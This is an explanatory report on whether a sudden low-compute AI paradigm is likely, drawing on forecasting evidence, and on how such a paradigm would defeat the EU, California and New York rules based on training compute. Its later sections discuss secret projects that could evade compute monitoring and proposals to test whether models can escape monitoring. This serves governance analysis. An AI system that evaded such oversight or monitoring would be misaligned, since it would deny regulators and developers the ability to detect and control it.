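Even a simple new paradigm could still take years to develop. The commenter observed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers took many years to get from that core to today's models.

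### What the Riemann proof does to the argument

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple idea could stay hidden. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Nobody had solved it, even though a solution would bring $1 million and lasting fame. Byrnes imagined a critic replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and he answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

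On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It supports Byrnes's point that an old problem can be solved suddenly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, prize problems that include Riemann's, by the end of the year. An LLM had first solved a somewhat famous open problem only six months earlier.

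The rest of the comparison now counts against Byrnes. The proof came from a leading AI company using a deep-learning model, after the industry had spent many billions of dollars on such models, which is close to what the imagined critic predicted. The proof also weakens his claim that existing human knowledge sets a ceiling for LLMs. He expected them to remain research tools like Google or a programming library, but Claude contributed far more than that. If LLMs keep improving this way, they may reach superintelligence before anyone finds a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes acknowledges this possibility but does not expect it.

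However, Alpöge guided the work, so the proof isn't an example of an AI acting alone. As Williams notes, models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. Byrnes's own test, building a large company without help, is more like planning a wedding than solving a math problem.

Byrnes also suggested that the proof might turn out to be elegant, and it is too early to tell. Alpöge's version, which he wrote with Claude in the proof language Lean, ran to about 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Alpöge had expected something like this, writing "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," as quoted in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t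 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But 76,000 lines is still very long for a simple idea, and Rubinstein's working guide to the argument has 265 pages and leaves thirteen of its assumptions without a full written proof. A first solution can evidently be far more complicated than necessary, which is a reason to expect the first version of a new AI method to be inefficient too.

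### How often have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden advances to help judge how likely one is in AI. It started mostly from cases that people had suggested as possible jumps and kept those that looked promising after a brief check, so the results overstate how often technologies in general jump.

The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record speed of a vehicle has been rising by 2 km/h a year, and a new design beats last year's record by 60 km/h. That is 30 years of progress in one year, so the design arrived 29 years early. AI Impacts calls 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and 100 years or more a large one. A *robust* discontinuity is one that clearly departs from the earlier trend. This last condition matters because old records are patchy, and a gap in the data can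 look like a jump. The main counts come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*:

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|--|--|
| Case studies | 21 |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| All jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 |
| Events that caused a robust jump of at least 100 years | 10 |

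*Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace's 2020 summary for AI Impacts, reports another five events that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. So only about a quarter of the 63 events produced a robust jump. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of jumps, because one event can cause jumps in many trends, and a researcher can always define more trends.

The ten largest events differ greatly in importance. They include the first nuclear weapons but also the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that was far larger than any before it and lost money. A new kind of technology can arrive without a jump in the result people care about. Penicillin was a radically better treatment for syphilis, but AI Impacts found that it did not advance the decline in American deaths from the disease by more than ten years. The speed of travel across the Atlantic, by contrast,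 jumped by more than ten years' progress at least seven times.

The study makes it hard to dismiss Byrnes's scenario as unprecedented, but it is less useful for estimating how likely that scenario is. Its cases are a biased sample, and few of them resemble a field in which many rich companies compete to improve the same product and measure their progress every month.

### How long until the next paradigm?

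The blogger Scott Alexander uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law to estimate when the next paradigm will arrive. The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within the current paradigm's lifetime. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter. In that quarter, the time left is at most a third of the time already past. A paradigm that is nine years old thus has a 25% chance of ending within three years. In general, if a paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that the next one takes longer than *t* years is

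P(*T* > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and modern deep learning. The last row of the table extends it to neural networks as a whole.

| Next advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
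| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | about 13% |

Alexander concludes that even people who think general AI needs a new paradigm should give general AI a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This figure assumes that the next paradigm will lead to general AI. If the chance of that were only 50%, the figure would fall to about 13%. Byrnes guesses that his own paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". Applied to the age of deep learning, the rule puts only a 37% probability on that range, with 24% before it and 39% after it.

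Alexander's list of landmarks can be used to test the assumption. He puts 43 years between the multilayer network of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010. A forecaster who applied the rule every year in between would each time have given a 25% chance that the next landmark would arrive within a third of the time already past. It did arrive that soon for forecasts made from 1999 onward, which is the last quarter of the interval. The same fraction holds for an interval of any length, so the rule is automatically right on average if people apply it at random moments.

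The main question is whether 2026 is a random moment. The later intervals on the list are seven, five and two years, so the pace seems to be increasing. But the recent landmarks are smaller, and anyone who writes such a list in 2026 will remember minor advances from 2022 better than minor ones from 1982. The choice of landmark also affects the answer. If the step-by-step reasoning of 2024 counted as an advance on the scale of the transformer, the 25% point would be about eight months away. The list has too few breaks as big as deep learning to test the rule on them.

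Alexander thinks the rule's estimates are too slow because the number of AI researchers is growing. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. Measuring the transformer's age in total effort instead of years would then move the 25% point from three years to just over one, and the 50% point from nine years to less than three.

Most of those researchers are improving LLMs, though, and Alexander expects the big laboratories to avoid risky new paradigms as long as LLMs keep getting better. He also doubts that a new paradigm would bring a jump. He thinks that if LLMs stalled, the laboratories would spend a few months trying alternatives, and progress would then continue from the same point at the same rate. So even his short waiting times don't support Byrnes's scenario.

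### How much should an announcement change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

The record of the 62 earlier alternatives suggests a starting chance of about 1 in 64, or odds of 1 to 63, for a project outside deep learning. The percentages in the next table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from 1 in 64.

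| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Chance of success afterward |
|--|--|--|--|
| The group announces a breakthrough | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| The same, but real discoverers tend to stay quiet | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| The group does well on a test it chose | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| The group passes a broad test that outsiders chose and ran | 50% | 1% | 44% |

A bare announcement is hardly evidence of a real discovery, because a group without one can make the same claim just as easily. It can even lower the odds that the discovery is real, if people with a real one have more reason to keep it secret. Passing a test by outsiders is strong evidence because a group without a working method would rarely pass.

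The Riemann proof is a real example. Claimed proofs "appear every year and almost all are wrong", as Maier writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose one in a thousand is right, and a wrong proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing every computer check. A proof that passes then has about a 99.9% chance of being right. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code, and several independent programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof before anyone had understood the argument.

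A 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI, came out the same day but had no such certificate. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and mathematicians were still working through the draft four days after its release.

The success of LLMs has made mathematical proofs weaker evidence for a claimed new paradigm. A start-up that solved famous open problems in 2020 would have needed something new, but in December 2026 it might be secretly using an LLM. If half of the groups with a new method could solve such problems, and one in five groups without one could do so using an LLM, a start-up's success would raise the chance that its claim is true from 1.6% to only 4%. Examiners would also have to rule out a hidden LLM, perhaps by watching the system learn an unfamiliar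 subject on a small computer with no network connection.

### Projects that announce nothing

Failed claims are good evidence about groups that make claims, but much weaker evidence about groups that don't, because the two kinds of group may differ in ways that affect their chances of success. A start-up that needs money or staff has to attract attention, whatever the state of its research, while a group with a working method may prefer to hide it.

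This problem is especially serious in Byrnes's scenario. He expects the new method to need so little computing power that its developers would not have to raise much money. They would also have little reason to release early versions, since their engineers could spend that time improving the method. The successful project would then never appear on a list of announced claims, so a century of failed announcements would not be evidence against it.

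Silent projects almost certainly had no successes in past years either, since the results would be visible by now, but nobody knows how many such projects there were. GCRI's researchers guessed that about six projects were hidden in 2020. If all six failed, the success rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a hundred failures, the upper limit would be about 3%.

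Expensive projects are also harder to hide. A project that needs tens of thousands of chips has suppliers, investors and a large staff, and some of them will talk, as sources did about OpenAI's Q*. A secret success by an unknown group is plausible mainly if the method needs little computing power, which is the same guess the rest of Byrnes's argument depends on.

A forecaster therefore needs two estimates. The base rate is suited to judging the next company that announces a new paradigm. The waiting-time rule, despite its faults, is a better starting point for estimating the chance that anyone will find one in the next ten years.

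### If AI systems find the next paradigm

AI systems might discover a new paradigm themselves. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

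Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

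They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending the time savings that employees report gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. These dates are fairly close, but several depend on the same estimate for one company, so an error in that estimate would shift them together.

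The group's forecasts have missed in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. By November, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

Byrnes expected LLMs to help with the search for a new paradigm only in the way earlier research tools had. If METR is right about a 1.7-fold acceleration, that expectation is hard to reconcile with it. If the search sped up by the same factor, the three-year wait for a 25% chance of another advance like the transformer would shrink to about 21 months.

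However, METR estimated the pace of work on existing kinds of models, which may be easier to automate. An AI researcher can adjust an LLM and see within hours whether its score improves, but a new paradigm may at first do worse on every familiar test. On the other hand, a new design's scaling curve can be measured, and small training runs take little compute, so AI systems could try thousands of designs that no human team would have time to test. They might also reach superhuman research ability by improving LLMs alone, without a new paradigm.

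A discovery made this way would probably come from one of the largest developers, because they would have the strongest AI researchers. They could immediately run a promising method on hundreds of thousands of chips, which could produce a faster jump than a small group could manage, even if the first version were inefficient. The jump would be less of a surprise than the one Byrnes describes, because AI would already be doing most research. Byrnes doesn't think it matters much who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens after it.

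## What would a low-compute route do to rules based on computing power?

A route to general AI that needed little computing power would bypass most of the rules that now single out the most powerful models. A system trained for a year on one gaming card would use nearly 4,000 times less compute than the European Union's threshold for extra safety duties. Ordinary progress is also weakening these rules, though more slowly. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less compute than California's threshold. Other kinds of rules would cover more of these cases, but none would give regulators a reliable way to find a small group working in private.

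### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators want to identify dangerous models before anyone can use them, so they need something they can measure early. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. For an ordinary LLM, the total is about

*C* = 6 *N* *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process, and another four to calculate how the weights should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

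Compute is also expensive. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A threshold at that level doesn't affect universities, hobbyists or most start-ups, so the rules need no special exemptions for them.

Large training runs also depend on a few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments can therefore monitor or restrict sales at a handful of points in the supply chain.

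### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of the model's abilities or number of users.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

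The US government also regulates the chips themselves. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends licensing to some data centers that Chinese companies use remotely, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Rule | What it applies to | What it requires |
|--|--|--|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
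| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million | A public report on each model and incident reports within 15 days; larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| US chip rule | Advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | A license |

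### Slow erosion

Developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continues, an ability that takes *C*₀ FLOP today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 6^*t*

after *t* years. A tenfold saving takes log 10 / log 6, or about 1.29 years. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would therefore fall below the EU's 10^25 in about 15 months. The rental bill would fall from $140 million to $14 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

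The sixfold figure is uncertain. In 2024, Ho and other colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold saving | Time to a thousandfold saving |
|--|--|--|
| Threefold | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 3.9 years |
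| Tenfold | 12 months | 3.0 years |

Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves only 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Suppose efficiency improved sixfold a year until an ability needed only 10^25 FLOP, and threefold a year after that. The compute needed for that ability would then take about five and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP, instead of just under four at a constant sixfold rate.

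Lawmakers have time to respond to erosion at this pace. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, although the legislature would have to make the change. But it is not obvious which way the threshold should move, because a single number can't both cover every model with a certain dangerous ability and cover only the most advanced models. The first aim requires lowering the threshold about sixfold a year, which would bring in more and more developers, while the second requires it to follow the most advanced models' training compute, up or down.

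### Leading models below the threshold

The erosion of compute thresholds had reached new models by 2026, although it was expected to affect older abilities first. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

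Nearly all of SB 53's safety duties concern "frontier models", which the law defines by compute. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to publish the required report for its models below that threshold. It must report critical incidents involving models above the threshold, but the law only encourages it to report incidents involving models below it. On this reading, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the law's main requirements. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could decide not to.

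The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models, though Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many. In a discussion of the statement on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov cautioned that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The same discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), began with a worry about international agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would publish improvements in algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every computer cluster big enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, more clusters are big enough, and some may be unmonitored. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the important figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities.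 He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

### Sudden failure

The sudden jump that Steven Byrnes forecasts would defeat compute thresholds much more thoroughly. He guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI from scratch. He doesn't give a training time, so converting his guess into FLOP requires assuming one. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second, or several times more with low-precision numbers. The table uses the lower speed and assumes that the card runs continuously.

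| Assumption | Total compute | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
|--|--|--|--|
| One card for a month | 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 46,000 times below | 460,000 times below |
| One card for a year | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3,800 times below | 38,000 times below |
| One card for 20 years, about as long as a person takes to grow up | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 190 times below | 1,900 times below |
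| 4,200 cards for a year | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Slightly above | 9 times below |

Assuming a year best fits Byrnes's other estimate, that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest LLMs of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a thousandth would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The last row allows for an objection about memory. The human brain has roughly 10^14 connections. Storing one byte for each would take about 100 terabytes, and a gaming card holds 24 gigabytes, so the developers would need about 4,200 cards. Byrnes thinks a program would have to store far less than this. But even if he is wrong, the system would barely reach the EU's threshold and would remain well below California's.

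At the long-run trend of a sixfold gain each year, ordinary progress would deliver a thousandfold saving in compute in about 3.9 years, or by late 2030. Shrinking a training run of 10^26 FLOP until a gaming card could finish it in a year would take just under six years, if the trend held for small training runs. The new method would therefore suddenly create a situation regulators may face within several years anyway. They would lose the time to notice and amend the law, and the early warning they get when high-compute models show a dangerous ability before low-compute ones do.

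Other features of the current laws would also fail. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known. Few of these groups would have $500 million in revenue. Chip controls would help little, because many suitable cards are already privately owned. SB 53's definition of a foundation model requires training on "a broad data set", so a developer might even argue that it doesn't cover a system that learned mainly from its own experience.

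The European Commission could in principle designate a low-compute model because of its abilities, but it would have to learn of the model first, and the developer might never put it on the market.

### Should regulators keep compute thresholds?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defense of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which treats the thresholds as a first filter. Regulators use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine what precautions they need. The filter has to be cheap, available early and hard to evade, and it has to miss few dangerous models, but it doesn't have to measure danger accurately.

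Regulators need some filter because nobody can examine every model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million, most of them small or slightly altered versions of others. Heim and Koessler argue that compute was the best filter available, though not sufficient alone. They call the debate over whether ability thresholds are better "misguided" because regulators can use both.

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware helps decide which ideas succeed. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to its training compute.

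One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B surpassed in 2024. Falcon had about 22 times as many weights, but Llama 3 trained on more text and, by the formula above, used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. That is a large saving within a year, but much smaller than the difference in size suggests, and it fits the slow trend better than a sudden break.

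Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that Hooker's examples show where to set the threshold, not that compute is useless. Every leading general system so far came from a large training run, so a filter based on compute would have found their developers. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this reply, because a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the new models from Anthropic, a leading company. It also complicates the claim that outsiders can verify compute, because they had overestimated Anthropic's figures. A regulator with access to the company's records should do better.

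Hooker proposed adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler saw promise in *effective compute*, which multiplies the actual compute by the efficiency of the method. If methods have become 36 times as efficient since a chosen starting date, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. This would correct for gradual gains in efficiency, but it would not help with an unknown paradigm, because regulators can't calculate the efficiency of a method they have never seen.

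#### Limits based on prediction error

Another substitute for raw compute is *pretraining loss*, the error a language model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on this measure, and not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss limit accounts for better algorithms automatically, because better algorithms lower the loss.

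But a model's ability can rise a lot while its loss barely changes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the test settings differed. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

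Pretraining loss is even less suited than compute to rules for a new paradigm, because every method uses compute but only systems that learn by predicting text have a pretraining loss.

### What the alternatives would cover

The alternatives differ most in how they treat three kinds of developer. The table assumes that each rule applies alone, without a compute threshold.

| Basis of the rule | A leading developer's model below 10^26 FLOP | A rich laboratory with no product | A few people with a gaming card |
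|--|--|--|--|
| Revenue over $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Valuation or money raised | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Tests of ability | Covered | Covered if examiners get access | Covered on paper, but hard to find |
| "Precursor" traits | Covered if the model has them | Covered if examiners get access | Covered on paper, but hard to find |
| Limits on research | Covered | Covered | Covered on paper, but hard to find |

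**Duties based on a company's size** would solve the problem that Kaplan's figures raise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so such duties would cover it however little compute any one model took. California and New York already have revenue tests, but these narrow the group of regulated developers rather than extend the rules to models that used less compute.

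Revenue thresholds, however, could miss new laboratories such as SSI, which has raised about $8 billion but has no product. A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, adds tests for a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees in AI work. SSI would meet the first two, so the initiative would include it. Keen Technologies, which raised $20 million, and Vicarious at its peak would meet neither.

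The initiative also requires a company's systems to reach a certain level of ability. California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a measure with the same two requirements, under which a new state commission would set that level. Requiring both keeps a rich company with weak systems from facing heavy regulation, but it also exempts a small company with a powerful system.

**Ability tests** address the danger directly, however a system works. Their main weakness is timing, since examiners need a system to test. If one training run took a method from unimpressive to superhuman, as Byrnes thinks possible, a test at the end would come too late to prevent the danger. Tests during training would be better, and California's government proposed them in November 2026, along with baseline standards for all AI companies and a state power to order shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's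 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could apply these standards to a small company only if it knew what the company was building.

Anthropic's proposal would test what a model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and would measure how much AI contributes to building its successor. Independent examiners would have access to the company's internal work. The plan suits large developers well but would do little about a group that keeps its research secret.

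Rules based on precursor traits would let the government act before a system became superintelligent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with traits on a list of warning signs. It has not become law. Such a ban would apply to any paradigm, but the list has to be broad enough to catch an unfamiliar system and narrow enough to spare ordinary ones. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. The list could also catch a brain-like system too late, because traits drawn from experience with LLMs may not appear in such a system until late in its training.

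### Limits on research

If a small group could build general AI with little computing power, governments could prevent it only by acting before anyone discovered the method. MIRI draws this conclusion in its proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and move any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips to a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could make advanced AI easier to build.

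The limits on chips would not be enough on their own. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, nearly 200 times as many as one gaming card. A group using Byrnes's method could stay far below the limit, so the treaty would have to rely on its research restrictions.

A milder approach would limit the compute that companies spend on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

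*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. If both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast. If regulators freeze *K* while labor quadruples, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast. This could slow the erosion of compute thresholds, because experiments at large companies produce many of the savings. California's proposed power to cap AI systems that design their own successors could have a similar effect. But neither policy would do much about an idea that researchers could test on a single card.

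Byrnes doubts that any government could control such work. He thinks researchers will reach the new paradigm by trying out toy models and publishing papers and code. He calls regulating these researchers "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also thinks campaigns against LLMs may backfire, since people developing more dangerous alternatives can present their work as safer or easier to control.

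Withholding research has a precedent in 1940, when American physicists agreed to keep sensitive papers on nuclear fission out of journals. But they were a small community facing the prospect of war, and a bomb still required uranium or plutonium from huge industrial plants. There are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, and Byrnes's method would not need such plants.

Limits on research would also seriously harm open science. A rule against new ways of learning could cover Mamba, AXIOM and the Tiny Recursive Model, which were described in public papers and are not close to general AI. A broader rule might cover neuroscience, because a paper on how the cortex learns could help both a doctor and an AI developer. If a ban had applied to GCRI's 62 alternatives to deep learning in 2020, it would have stopped many harmless projects and prevented no successes. Supporters of limits can answer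 that one success might be catastrophic and impossible to undo, so a low success rate is not enough reason to reject them.

A ban would also make secrecy more common. ARC Prize was able to show that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-like hierarchy added little because Sapient had published its code. Honest researchers would stop publishing, while those willing to break the law would continue in private. Regulators would then have fewer papers from which to learn that a method that needs less compute was starting to work.

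A narrower rule could reduce these burdens by requiring a confidential report only when a system passes a specified test of general ability, regardless of how much compute it used. Most academic projects would never have to file one. But the rule relies on developers to run the test and report the result, and a group that wanted to hide a discovery could do neither.
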